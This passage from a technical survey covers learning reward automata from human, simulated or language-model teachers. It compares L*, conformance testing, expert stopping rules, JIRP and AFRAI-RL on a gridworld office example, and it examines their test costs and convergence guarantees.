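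Uniform draws have a drawback for a human teacher, however. The full gridworld office has eight events, so a random label contains four of them on average. If each event has its own square, the agent can encounter at most one at a time, and only 9 of the 256 labels can ever occur. Almost every test would describe an impossible run, such as one in which the robot is at the coffee machine, in the office and on two marked locations in the same step. The simulated teacher could assign a value to such a run, but a person may have no opinion about it.

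### Putting a person in the teacher's place

A human can supply the correct values for these tests by comparing each run with a reference trajectory. In the office task, one comparison per run is enough if the reference is cd, which is worth 1. A new run is worth 0 if the person finds it worse than cd, 1 if they find the two equally good, and 2 if they prefer the new run. The learner then checks this value against its hypothesis.

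The person can set the reference at the start by saying that a plain coffee delivery is worth 1. Alternatively, the learner can wait until its table contains a sequence of each rank and use one of middle rank. With more possible values, the learner can use each answer to choose the next reference. Two comparisons can distinguish up to seven values and three can distinguish up to fifteen, if the learner has a reference trajectory for each value it compares against.

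Having the person compare random pairs of sequences, with no reference, would be simpler but much less likely to expose the mail-blind hypothesis. That hypothesis misorders a pair only if one run delivers coffee alone and the other delivers coffee and mail, which happens in 0.68% of random pairs. By comparison, 4.9% of single runs reveal the error when the person compares them with cd. The mail-blind hypothesis would pass 74 tests on random pairs about 60% of the time. Random pairs work well against the plant-blind hypothesis, which misorders 22.7% of them. Most random runs are worth 0, so the person will usually say that a ruined delivery is no better than the other run in the pair, while the hypothesis ranks it higher.

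Testing by comparison may also avoid some of the problems with reading. The person does not need to see the hypothesis or its predictions, so they cannot be biased towards accepting it in the way that Siu and colleagues' participants apparently were. They also don't have to think of the difficult cases, because the learner draws them.

The number of random tests depends on how many hypotheses the learner proposes. If it proposed the same three as L* did earlier, random tests would refute the first two after a total of about 18 comparisons on average. The third hypothesis, which is correct, would have to pass all 102 tests required at a third query. Besides the comparisons that fill the table, the teacher would therefore make about 120, which would take 20 minutes at ten seconds each. The worst case of 1,167 comparisons would take more than three hours. A learner that stores earlier answers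 can save some of this time because short sequences often recur. Only about 700 of 1,167 random draws would be distinct sequences.

People also make mistakes, which the guarantee does not allow for. If a person judges 1% of runs wrongly, a correct hypothesis passes all 102 tests only 36% of the time. Otherwise the learner receives a false counterexample, and it may add states that the target does not have or find that no set of values satisfies all the constraints. Hsiung and colleagues assume a consistent teacher and leave inconsistent answers to future work. Wrongly agreeing with an incorrect hypothesis on one run does less harm, because the remaining tests can still detect the error.

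One precaution is to ask the person again about every apparent counterexample before acting on it, which takes only a few more questions. If the person's repeated mistakes were independent, the correct hypothesis would then pass about 99% of the time. Asking again would not help if the person always overlooked the same thing, such as a trampled plant in the middle of a long run.

The person's general knowledge of the task can also reduce the number of queries they have to answer. In *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting*, Kopystiański and Otop (2026) say that L* makes too many queries for people to answer by hand. Their learner receives rules that the target is known to obey, and checks each hypothesis against them before consulting the teacher. They work with automata that read tree-structured data, but their method extends an earlier one for automata that read sequences.

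In the office, one such rule is that coffee followed by mail has the same effect as mail followed by coffee. A program can check this rule for sequences of every length by testing whether both orders lead to the same state from each state of the hypothesis. L*'s second hypothesis breaks the rule because it gives cmd the value 2 and mcd the value 1. At least one of these values must be wrong, and a single membership query shows which, without any random tests.

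The mail-blind hypothesis also satisfies this rule, because it ignores mail in either order. Another rule, that nothing after a trampled plant changes a run's value, would immediately show that the plant-blind hypothesis is wrong. But a person has to think of the plants to write that rule, whereas a random test can produce a case that nobody thought of.

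## Rens and colleagues: systematic tests and a stopping rule set by an expert

A learner that tests its hypothesis on random sequences can never be certain that the hypothesis is correct, and will almost certainly miss an error that appears only after one long series of events. Conformance testing replaces the random sequences with a test suite, a fixed list of sequences that a program computes from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives the right value to every sequence on the list, it is correct, provided that the target has no more than a given number of states.

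No finite test suite is conclusive without a limit on the target's number of states. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, call a suite *k*-complete if it exposes every error whenever the target has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis.

### How the W-method builds its tests

The best-known suite of this kind comes from the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed independently in the 1970s. Each test starts with an access sequence, which takes the hypothesis to one of its states. The middle part is any series of up to *k* + 1 events, including none. The test ends with a suffix from a small set called W, which must be chosen so that, for any two of the hypothesis's states, at least one suffix produces different values. The suite contains every combination of these three parts.

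For the office task, the empty suffix, d and cd are enough. These are the values they give in the six states of the plant-blind hypothesis:

| State | Access sequence | Value now | Value after d | Value after cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee | c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mail | m | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | cm | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Done-1 | cd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Done-2 | cmd | 2 | 2 | 2 |

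No two rows match, so the suffixes identify every state. The test cpd exposes the hypothesis's error, where c is the access sequence, p is the middle part and d is the suffix.

The method works for roughly the following reason. If a hypothesis with *n* states passes every test, its access sequences must also lead to *n* different states in the target, because the target gives the same distinct rows of values. The target has at most *k* other states, and *k* further events are enough to reach any of them, since each event on a shortest route leads to a new state. One more event tries out every transition, and the suffix checks that the transition leads where the hypothesis predicts. A full proof must also handle target states that the suffixes fail to tell apart.

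### What the tests cost a person

The number of tests is the number of states times the number of middle parts times the number of suffixes. With five events, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 middle parts for *k* = 1 and 781 for *k* = 3. Allowing for one more state multiplies the number of middle parts by about five. In the full gridworld, with 256 labels, even *k* = 1 requires 65,793 middle parts.

The plant-blind hypothesis has one state fewer than the target, so a suite that is certain to expose it needs *k* = 1 and has at most 6 × 31 × 3 = 558 tests. The mail-blind hypothesis has three states fewer, which requires *k* = 3 and at most 4 × 781 × 3 = 9,372 tests. Removing duplicate sequences leaves 406 and 6,906 tests. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need over an hour for the smaller suite and 19 hours for the larger.

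In practice the learner can stop at the first counterexample. If it starts with the shortest tests, it finds the plant-blind error within 95 tests and the mail-blind error within 155. The full cost falls on a correct hypothesis, which has to pass every test. L* can save some of it, because its table already holds many of the answers. For the correct seven-state hypothesis that L* reached in the earlier run, the numbers are:

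| Extra states allowed (*k*) | Tests according to the formula | Different tests L* has not yet asked | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 651 | 364 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 3,276 | 2,236 | 6 hours |
| 3 | 16,401 | 11,661 | 32 hours |

The first row means that if somebody could vouch that the target has at most seven states, the human teacher could accept the hypothesis without answering another question. Random testing required 102 tests at this stage and still allowed for errors on up to 5% of sequences. The 364 tests for *k* = 1 rule out every error, however rare, for any target with up to eight states.

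But people don't think of their wishes in terms of states, so they have little basis for choosing *k*. A forgotten wish can add one state or several. In the office, the wish to protect the plants adds one state, while the wish for mail adds three, because the automaton must track the mail both with and without the coffee and give the combined delivery its own value. Somebody who vouches for *k* = 1 is therefore claiming to have forgotten almost nothing.

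Systematic tests are also little help with an error that only one long sequence reveals. For example, a task in the previous section rewards only runs that start with a particular series of eight events. If the hypothesis gives every run a reward of 0, the W-method would find the error for certain with a large enough *k*, but it could need 488,281 tests if it started with the shortest.

### Cutting the number of tests with prior knowledge

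Kruger and colleagues note that when engineers learn models of software, the test suites account for most of the interactions with the system. Many of those tests are pointless because they continue after an irreversible error. For instance, once a network protocol has closed a connection, it responds to every later message with an error. If both the hypothesis and the real system behave this way, a test can stop at its first error without weakening the suite's guarantee. If the engineer also knows in advance which inputs cause errors, the test can stop just before one. On a toy version of a security protocol, stopping at the first error shortens all seven tests, and advance knowledge leaves a single test with two inputs. Across their experiments, limited knowledge made learning about ten times faster, and strong but realistic knowledge sped it up by several orders of magnitude.

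The same idea applies to the office, where a run is over once the robot has delivered coffee or trampled a plant. If the person explains this at the start, no test needs to go beyond that point. For the correct hypothesis with *k* = 1, this reduces the 364 new questions to 109, which take about 18 minutes to answer. The person has to say whether a run is over, because ruined and unfinished runs both have the value 0.

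The guarantee now depends on the rule being correct. If the robot could make up for a trampled plant by replacing it, no shortened test would reveal this. When the engineer's knowledge may be wrong, Kruger and colleagues alternate between the shortened suite and a fuller one, favouring whichever has found more counterexamples so far. A wrong hypothesis may then fail sooner, but a correct one still has to pass the fuller suite.

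Prior knowledge can take other forms. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) uses rewriting rules that let a learner infer the answers to some queries without asking them, as in the earlier example of coffee and mail in either order. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes adaptive algorithms that start from models of similar systems, which can speed up learning considerably if the systems are closely alike. A robot that moves to a second office could start with the automaton from the first.

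A person may also have no opinion about some tests, particularly those that describe impossible runs. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, let the teacher answer "don't know". The learner looks for any automaton that agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher has an opinion. The teacher can also state a link between two sequences, such as "if you accept this one, you must accept that one". They designed the method for verifying distributed systems. It makes only the membership queries easier for a human, because the teacher must still check a complete hypothesis and return a counterexample.

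A stronger assumption about the target can reduce the number of questions much further. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, assume that the target is a short formula in linear temporal logic, interpreted over finite runs. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It then compares its current hypothesis with another formula on the list, finds a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the teacher whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates one of the two. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent, and the learner drops the other formula without asking a question. When only the hypothesis is left, it must be equivalent to the target, as long as the target was on the list.

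Roy and Huang tested this on 36 targets with a simulated teacher, and the learner found all of them. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when it could use any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it used only runs that the environment allowed. The lists had up to 5.1 million formulas. The teacher could also give hints in plain language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", and correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

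This is partly because there are far fewer short formulas than automata. There are about 8 × 10³² ways to fill in the transitions and values of a seven-state automaton with five events and three possible values. Some of the person's wishes in the office are simple enough for this method. A formula with seven parts can express which runs are worth at least 1: those in which the robot tramples no plant before it picks up a coffee and none from then until it reaches the desk. The runs worth 2 need a second, longer formula. The method assumes that the target is on the list, much as the W-method assumes a limit on the number of states, and a person who does not know formal logic may find this assumption just as hard to vouch for.

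### Letting a language model answer most of the tests

The learner could ask just as many questions but put most of them to a language model that has a description of the task, and the person could check only some of the answers. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a language model in this way for membership queries. A language model can also write whole automata. The learner in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with such automata as candidates and can discard them during the run.

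The closest existing system to this division of labour is CEDAR, which learns automata for instructions to an agent in the game Minecraft. In Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), in *CEDAR*, GPT-5.5 reads an instruction such as "sleep at night" and decides whether a given sequence of events complies with it. The learning algorithm expects some of these answers to be wrong and reconciles contradictory ones. For instructions that restrict the agent's behaviour, people supplied counterexamples by annotating the agent's runs, demonstrating the task or judging sequences directly. They supplied few of them:

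| Instruction | Counterexamples from people | States in the final automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues also compared CEDAR with two systems in which a language model writes the agent's program. Told to collect diamonds but sleep at night, CEDAR's agent found a diamond and obeyed the restriction in all five trials. Four versions of the other two systems had five trials each, and none did both in the same trial. These few trials show that CEDAR's automata were useful, but not that they were correct. People supplied no counterexamples for this comparison, so it doesn't measure how much their counterexamples helped. Where people did supply counterexamples, they did not work through a test suite, so errors may remain in situations that nobody thought of. Chen and colleagues warn that a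 mistaken counterexample from a person can lead the learner to the wrong automaton.

Chen and colleagues introduced faults into correct automata for the agent's skills and recorded how often running the faulty automata in the game produced a counterexample. The average was 94%, though it was only 49% for emerald ore. They report this average as a reliability figure, but it does not measure the reliability of the language model's answers.

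*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) provides more direct evidence on language models' mistakes, using arithmetic. Researchers asked a language model the same simple questions 20 times each and recorded how often it was wrong. In one task, the model had to say which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. When the researchers chose numbers that the model handled well, it was often right every time and never wrong in more than 10% of attempts. When they chose numbers without regard to this, it was often wrong more than half the time and sometimes wrong every time. If error rates for judgements about event sequences vary as much, the average would be a poor guide, because a test suite includes hard sequences as well as easy ones.

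A language model is also likely to guess when the description does not cover a case. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore let it answer "unsure", although in their experiments with L* they counted this as a no. If a person is available, the learner could ask that person about these cases instead.

The best use of the remaining checks depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. If it disagrees with a correct hypothesis, the learner receives a false counterexample, which the person can prevent by checking every disagreement. At a 2% error rate, the 364 tests for the correct office hypothesis would produce about seven such disagreements. Agreeing with a wrong hypothesis is more serious, but occasional errors are unlikely to cause this because a wrong hypothesis usually fails many tests. The plant-blind hypothesis, for example, fails 51 of the 406 different tests in its suite.

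But if the task description does not mention plants, the model would get all 51 tests wrong and agree with the plant-blind hypothesis on the entire suite. There would be no disagreements to check, so the person would have to look at some of the agreements as well. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of the 51 about 94% of the time, and the person would notice the mistake if they judged the run for themselves before seeing the model's answer.

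### Accepting a hypothesis that is good enough

All of these methods try to establish that the hypothesis is equivalent to the target, or close to it. A person who wants a useful robot may care only about how well it performs, and *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2021) bases its stopping rule on performance. An earlier version, *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), combined L* with conformance testing. The 2021 version runs no test suite and looks for counterexamples mainly while the agent is earning rewards.

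In their setting, the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions but not the reward automaton. The environment is the teacher, so to answer a membership query, the agent has to produce the sequence itself and see what rewards it receives. This can take several attempts because actions sometimes fail, so a program computes a strategy that produces the sequence in the fewest steps on average, counting restarts.

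A human expert contributes one number, an average reward per step that they know to be achievable. It need not be the best possible. The procedure then alternates between learning and exploitation:

1. The agent answers L*'s membership queries until L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A program calculates the best strategy according to the hypothesis and the average reward it should earn.
3. If this prediction is below the expert's value, the agent acts at random until it receives a reward that contradicts the hypothesis.
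4. Otherwise the agent follows the strategy for as long as the rewards match the predictions.
5. When a reward does not match, the agent gives the sequence to L* as a counterexample and returns to the first step.

The third step relies on a simple comparison. Let *V*(*H*) be the best average reward according to the hypothesis, *V*(*T*) the best according to the target, and *E* the expert's value. If

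*V*(*H*) < *E* ≤ *V*(*T*),

the hypothesis and the target predict different optimal rewards and so cannot be equivalent. One number from the expert can therefore refute a hypothesis without anyone judging a run. It does not supply the counterexample, which is why the agent has to search. Rens and colleagues prove that random actions, including restarts, will find one with probability 1, and they call this search "a weaker kind of conformance testing".

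They prove in their main theorem that, if the expert's value is achievable, the learner will with probability 1 reach a hypothesis whose predicted reward is at least that value. Each counterexample leads to a new hypothesis, and L* needs no more hypotheses than the target has states. After a limited number of rounds, either a prediction reaches the expert's value or the hypothesis is correct, and a correct hypothesis's prediction is the true optimum, which is at least the expert's value. They also prove that if the agent then follows the best strategy for its hypothesis, with probability 1 it either earns the predicted average in the long run or finds a counterexample. Together, the theorems guarantee that the agent will eventually earn at least the expert's value, but they set no limit on how long this takes.

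The rule treats the two kinds of error differently. Suppose the office robot starts again after every delivery, and that a round takes 10 steps and earns a reward of 1 with coffee alone, or takes 16 steps and earns 2 with coffee and mail. The average reward per step is 0.1 without mail and 0.125 with it, so the robot should collect the mail. A hypothesis that ignores mail predicts a best average of 0.1. If the expert asks for 0.1, the robot keeps delivering only coffee and never learns about the mail, because every reward matches the prediction. If the expert asks for 0.12, the prediction is too low, and the robot acts at random until a delivery with mail earns 2 instead of 1.

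The plant-blind hypothesis fails in a different way, by overvaluing routes that cross a plant. Suppose such a route shortens the round with mail to 12 steps. The hypothesis predicts an average of 0.167 on this route, which is more than the expert asked for. The robot takes the route and receives nothing for its first delivery, which is a counterexample. Trying to exploit an overvaluing error thus exposes it. If the plants are out of the way, the robot may never trample one, and the error remains but does not reduce its reward until somebody moves a plant.

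### The experiments and what the expert must know

Rens and colleagues tested their method on two small gridworld tasks. In both, the agent failed to move on 5% of its steps. They compared their method with deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict rewards.

In one task, the agent finds a treasure map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller. A machine with five states describes how the reward for each step depends on what came before. The best possible average reward is 9.884 per step, and the researchers set the expert's value at 9. Over ten trials, the learner made an average of 835 membership queries and found 509 counterexamples during exploitation.

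In the other task, the agent has to visit two kinds of marked square in the right order on a five-by-five grid. The best possible average is 0.1624 and the expert's value was 0.15. The average predicted from the first hypothesis was below 0.15, so the agent explored at random, soon found a counterexample and learned the correct machine. The learned machine needed only six states, although the researchers had written it with seven. L* used an average of 850 membership queries and 248 counterexamples on this task.

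The counterexample counts are puzzling, since L* should need at most five hypotheses for the treasure task and six for the other task. Rens and colleagues do not explain how they counted counterexamples.

In both tasks the method earned significantly more reward than deep Q-learning, but the comparison was uneven. The neural network's input included how often the agent had seen each kind of event but not their order, which affects the reward.

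The experiments also tested the stopping rule under favourable conditions. The researchers had the correct reward machine, so they could calculate the best possible average and set the expert's value at 91% and 92% of it. An expert without the machine would have to estimate what the agent can achieve. In the office, the expert would need to know that 0.12 per step is possible, which depends on the value of each delivery and the distances between the coffee, the mail and the desk. An estimate that is too low can leave the robot with a mediocre strategy, while one above the optimum keeps it searching for counterexamples even after it has the correct hypothesis.

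If the rewards come from a human instead of the environment, the agent cannot notice a wrong prediction by itself. The person would have to judge the hundreds of runs behind the membership queries and then keep watching during exploitation. The watching may not take much work, because an agent that follows a fixed strategy tends to repeat itself, and the person needs to judge each different label sequence only once. For example, a robot that always fetches coffee by the same route produces the same sequence on almost every round, apart from a few extra idle steps when a move fails.

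## JIRP and AFRAI-RL: the agent's own episodes as the test

An agent that trains on a hypothesis produces hundreds or thousands of runs. If the environment gives the correct rewards, each run also tests the hypothesis. A program compares the rewards the agent received with those the hypothesis predicts, and any difference is a counterexample. Rens and colleagues test their hypotheses this way during exploitation. Two groups had already worked out the idea in 2019, using simple forms of reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds.

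### JIRP

Xu and colleagues called their 2019 algorithm JIRP, for "joint inference of reward machines and policies". Its agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, called a Q-function, of the total reward to expect from each action in each position. JIRP keeps a separate Q-function for every state of the hypothesis, so the office robot can head for the desk if it has coffee and for the coffee machine if it doesn't. The algorithm repeats these steps:

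1. The agent runs one episode, which has a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Researchers call this rule ε-greedy.
2. The agent records the label and the real reward at every step. The Q-function in use learns from the real reward, and the others learn from the reward that the hypothesis would have paid in their states.
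3. A program runs the hypothesis on the recorded labels and compares its rewards with the real ones.
4. If they match throughout, the agent keeps the hypothesis and starts another episode.
5. If they differ anywhere, JIRP stores the episode and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all stored episodes. It then resets the Q-functions and continues with the new machine.

JIRP makes no membership queries. To find the smallest machine, it builds a logical formula that has a solution only if some one-state machine fits the stored episodes, and passes it to a solver. If there is no solution, it tries two states, then three, and so on. This can take a very long time because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

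In the office, suppose rewards are on the transitions and the first hypothesis gives reward 0 on all of them. The robot happens to pick up coffee and reach the desk, which gives the sequence cd with rewards 0 and 1. The smallest machine that fits has a single state and gives reward 1 for every arrival at the desk. The next time the robot arrives there without coffee, it gets 0, which contradicts this hypothesis. A one-state machine can't fit both episodes, so the next hypothesis has two states, and picking up coffee leads from one to the other.

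Xu and colleagues made three changes to speed up JIRP. The program collects counterexamples in batches before it infers a new machine, and it carries over Q-functions between equivalent states in the old and new machines. It also replaces the solver with a faster method that merges states as long as the result fits the stored episodes. Because the merged machine may not be the smallest, JIRP is no longer guaranteed to converge. The experiments used all three changes, so they did not test the version that is guaranteed to converge.

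| Environment | Steps per episode | Steps until JIRP's policy was optimal | Result of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car obeying right-of-way rules | 100 | 100,000 | Almost no reward after 2 million steps |
| Office of 9 × 12 squares, four tasks | 1,000 | 150,000 | 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like world of 21 × 21 squares, four tasks | 400 | 400,000 | 50% of the optimal reward after 600,000 steps |

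The other two methods were Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred so far, and a hierarchical method in which one controller chooses subtasks and another carries them out. Neither was a strong competitor on tasks where order matters. The car, for example, had to stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road, and a record of whether it had ever stopped cannot track that. The experiments therefore show that the right kind of memory helps a great deal, and that JIRP found it quickly. In the office, 150,000 steps are only 150 episodes, and JIRP inferred a new machine at most once every 30 episodes, so it needed no more than about five rounds of correction.

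### AFRAI-RL and the problem of membership queries

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) combined reinforcement learning with L\*. When L\* proposes a hypothesis, their program searches the stored runs for a counterexample. If there is none, the agent keeps exploring until it produces one or its training time runs out.

Membership queries are harder, because the agent has to produce each sequence itself, as in Rens and colleagues' method. Gaon and Brafman's agent tries up to a fixed number of times, and if it never succeeds, the program assumes the sequence earns nothing. In the office, if the agent repeatedly failed to produce cmd, a cell of L\*'s table would contain 0 instead of 2, and L\* would build its next hypothesis on a wrong answer. Gaon and Brafman prove convergence for a version of the algorithm in which the agent keeps trying until it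 succeeds.

They also tried a learner that asks no queries and merges states to fit the stored runs. According to *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023), the learners they used are sensitive to noise and often produce large automata even when the reward structure is simple.

AFRAI-RL, the algorithm that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trains the agent to answer the membership queries. Its queries include the rewards. For example, L\* may ask whether picking up coffee earns 0 and then reaching the desk earns 1, and the answer is yes or no. The agent has two sets of Q-functions, one for each kind of query:

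1. L\* finds a gap in its table and lists the queries that would fill it.
2. For each query, a program searches the stored episodes. The answer is yes if an episode starts with the same events and rewards, and no if it starts with the same events but pays differently.
3. If the stored episodes don't settle the query, the program builds a small automaton that pays 1 each time the next event in the sequence occurs. The agent trains its query Q-function on these artificial rewards until it produces the sequence or sees a reward that contradicts it. After 500 unsuccessful episodes the program enters a no, which it corrects if the sequence turns up later.
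4. Once the table is closed and consistent, L\* proposes a hypothesis. The agent trains its other Q-function on the real rewards until an episode contradicts the hypothesis.
5. L\* adds this episode and its prefixes to the table and returns to the first step.

The artificial rewards in the third step are only a rough guide. The small automaton stays in the same state when a wrong event occurs, so for the query cd it gives the full reward for coffee, mail and desk, which is a different sequence. Unanswerable queries also take many steps, for example 400,000 for 500 episodes of 800 steps each.

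The experiments compared AFRAI-RL to JIRP with its exact solver, another method for learning reward machines, and PPO2, a deep reinforcement learning method given the agent's past positions as input. In the office tasks, the letters a, b and c stand for marked squares that the agent had to visit in order.

| Task | Steps per episode | Steps until AFRAI-RL's policy was optimal | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
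| Office: a, b, a, c | 200 | 200,000 | None reached the optimum in 1 million steps |
| Office: b, c, a, b, c, a | 800 | 1.8 million | None in 2 million |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 4.0 million | JIRP after 4.5 million, the others not in 6 million |
| Make a hammer: string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400 | 190,000 | None in 400,000 |
| Make a spear: string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 400 | 170,000 | None in 250,000 |

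These are averages over ten runs. The paper claims that AFRAI-RL converges at least 88.8% faster than the other methods, but on the one task that JIRP also solved, AFRAI-RL needed about 89% as many steps as JIRP, a saving of 11%. Its advantage was clear on the other four tasks, which all reward a fixed series of four to six visits. An agent that explores at random seldom completes such a series, whereas the artificial rewards guide it through the series one event at a time.

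Both sets of experiments measured the agent's reward. A policy can be optimal even if the learned automaton is wrong, as long as the errors concern only runs that the best policy avoids. Such errors matter little to someone who wants one robot to do one job, but they matter more if that person wants to reuse the automaton in another building.

### When to stop waiting for a contradiction

If the hypothesis is correct, no counterexample ever arrives, and neither algorithm can conclude that the answer to its equivalence query is yes. In *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) end the equivalence query after a set number of episodes without a counterexample. They acknowledge that the teacher in this setting cannot say whether the hypothesis is right.

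The formula for REMAP's random tests shows what such a limit can establish. Suppose L\* has proposed its third hypothesis for the office, and the agent stops learning and runs the same policy for 102 independent episodes. If none of them contradicts the hypothesis, the user has a PAC guarantee, with ε and δ both at 0.05, over the distribution of runs that policy produces. This distribution is more useful than random sequences if the robot will go on using the policy, but the test provides no information about runs the policy never produces. The guarantee also requires the policy to stay fixed, whereas the agents in these algorithms continue to learn during the test, so the distribution of their episodes keeps changing.

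### Noisy rewards

Checking episodes for contradictions works well if the same sequence always earns the same reward. Otherwise, a mismatch may be due to chance. Velasquez and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that makes weak coffee 10% of the time, and delivering weak coffee earns no reward. JIRP would store a delivery that earned 1 and an identical one that earned 0, and no ordinary reward machine fits both. They let transitions be random and treat two rows of L\*'s table as different only if their reward frequencies differ by a statistically significant amount.

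*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; the longer version of a 2022 conference paper) considers rewards that vary within a known range. In a stochastic reward machine, each transition has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The user supplies a limit on the noise, and an episode contradicts the hypothesis only if some reward differs from the predicted average by more than this limit.

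If their algorithm can make the hypothesis fit all stored counterexamples by changing the predicted averages, it does so and keeps the states and transitions. Otherwise it infers a new machine, again the smallest that fits them.

The mail-blind hypothesis shows how noise can hide an error. It has one transition for all successful deliveries, although they should earn 1 without mail and 2 with it. If the noise never exceeds 0.2, one delivery of each kind refutes the hypothesis, because the two rewards are at least 0.6 apart and no average is within 0.2 of both. If the noise can be as large as 0.6, the rewards might be 1.3 and 1.8, and the algorithm can keep the faulty machine by moving its predicted average to about 1.55. If the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.6 and 0.6, the first pair of deliveries exposes the missing states only about 35% of the time. Further deliveries will eventually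 produce two rewards more than 1.2 apart, which no single average can fit.

Corazza and colleagues have to assume that noise does not permanently hide a difference between rewards. Noise could do this if some rewards are much noisier than others. For example, if one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, every reward from the first could also have come from the second, although their averages differ.

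Corazza and colleagues compared their algorithm with JIRP and with a simpler approach that replays each counterexample several times and averages the rewards. In the mine environment, the agent had to find equipment, collect gold or platinum and sell it at a fluctuating price. In the farm environment, it had to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. Corazza and colleagues' algorithm learned the optimal policy in both. JIRP ran out of time because it kept searching for larger machines to explain the noise. Averaging was slower in the mine and got stuck on the farm, where the agent rarely repeated a run the five times required. Without noise, all three did equally well.

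### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP learns a correct machine under certain conditions. Let |*M*| be the number of positions in the environment and |*A*| the number of states in the target. If every episode has at least

2^(|*M*|+1) × (|*A*| + 1) − 1

steps, then with probability 1 JIRP eventually reaches a machine that agrees with the target on all attainable sequences, and its policy converges to an optimal one. Xu and colleagues prove the same for AFRAI-RL with the same condition, and Corazza and colleagues use it to show that their algorithm will find any missing states.

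The proof for JIRP has three parts. First, the ε-greedy rule gives every action some chance at every step, so any attainable run that fits into an episode has a positive probability and will eventually occur. Second, the hypothesis can change only finitely many times. The target fits every stored episode, so the smallest machine that fits never has more states than the target. JIRP never returns to a rejected machine, because it keeps the episode that refuted that machine. Only finitely many machines with at most that many states can produce the rewards that occur, so JIRP must settle on one of them. Third, if this machine were wrong on some attainable sequence, it would also be wrong on one short enough to fit into an episode. The agent would eventually produce that sequence, and JIRP would have to change the machine again.

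This argument depends on the learner choosing the smallest machine that fits the counterexamples. Otherwise, the learner could memorise one counterexample after another in ever larger machines and never converge.

The theorem's condition on episode length looks impossible to meet. The office has 108 squares, so the first factor is 2^109, or about 6.5 × 10^32. For the target with five states and rewards on the transitions, each episode would need about 3.9 × 10^33 steps. A simulator that ran a billion steps per second would take more than 10^17 years to finish one episode. The episodes in the experiments had between 100 and 1,000 steps.

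The experiments could succeed anyway because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the longest counterexample that the proof cannot rule out. The number is huge because Xu and colleagues' proof uses only the labels. Somebody who sees only labels doesn't know where the robot is and has to track the set of squares where it might be, and 108 squares have 2^108 such sets.

Counting the combinations that can occur in an actual run gives a much lower number. At each step, the robot is on one square, and the target and the hypothesis are each in one state. If both machines have five states, there are at most 108 × 5 × 5 = 2,700 combinations. A shortest run that exposes an error never repeats a combination, because the robot could then skip the loop in between. Such a run therefore has at most 2,700 steps, and episodes of that length would be enough for the proof.

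To expose the plant-blind hypothesis, the robot needs to visit the coffee machine, a plant and the desk. Without obstacles, two squares in a 9 × 12 grid are at most 19 steps apart, so the robot can make all three visits in at most 57 of an episode's 200 steps.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't bound the number of episodes needed. Suppose the robot has learned to deliver coffee without mail, and the mail is five squares off its route. With four possible actions and ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy rule guarantees each action a probability of only 0.025. The policy may steer the robot back after each random step towards the mail, so the robot may need five such steps in a row. The chance of that is 0.025^5, or about one in 100 million. The robot will eventually find the mail, but this may take longer than the robot is in use.

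In practice, an agent probably finds many errors early, before it has settled on a route. In the basic version of JIRP, every new machine also resets the Q-functions, which makes the agent explore widely again. This is a reason to expect good results, but it doesn't guarantee them after any particular number of episodes.

Like any finite set of tests, the recorded episodes cannot prove the machine correct unless someone guarantees a limit on the target's size. JIRP chooses the smallest machine that fits them, which is sensible, but a person's wishes may include a rare exception that needs more states. The theorem shows that the hypothesis eventually stops changing, but the agent cannot tell whether it has.

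The machine is also guaranteed to be correct only on attainable sequences. In a typical run of the car experiment, the final machine differed from the true one, although both gave the same outputs on every sequence the roads allowed. If the roads changed, their outputs might differ.

The theorem assumes that a correct reward automaton exists. The AFRAI-RL paper shows that this is a weak assumption for episodes of limited length. If there are finitely many possible rewards, an automaton can have separate states for every possible run. A person could therefore reward the robot according to how often it visits a room, which no finite machine can do for runs of unlimited length. However, the automaton may be enormous, and learning it would take correspondingly long.

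### Replacing the reward signal with a person

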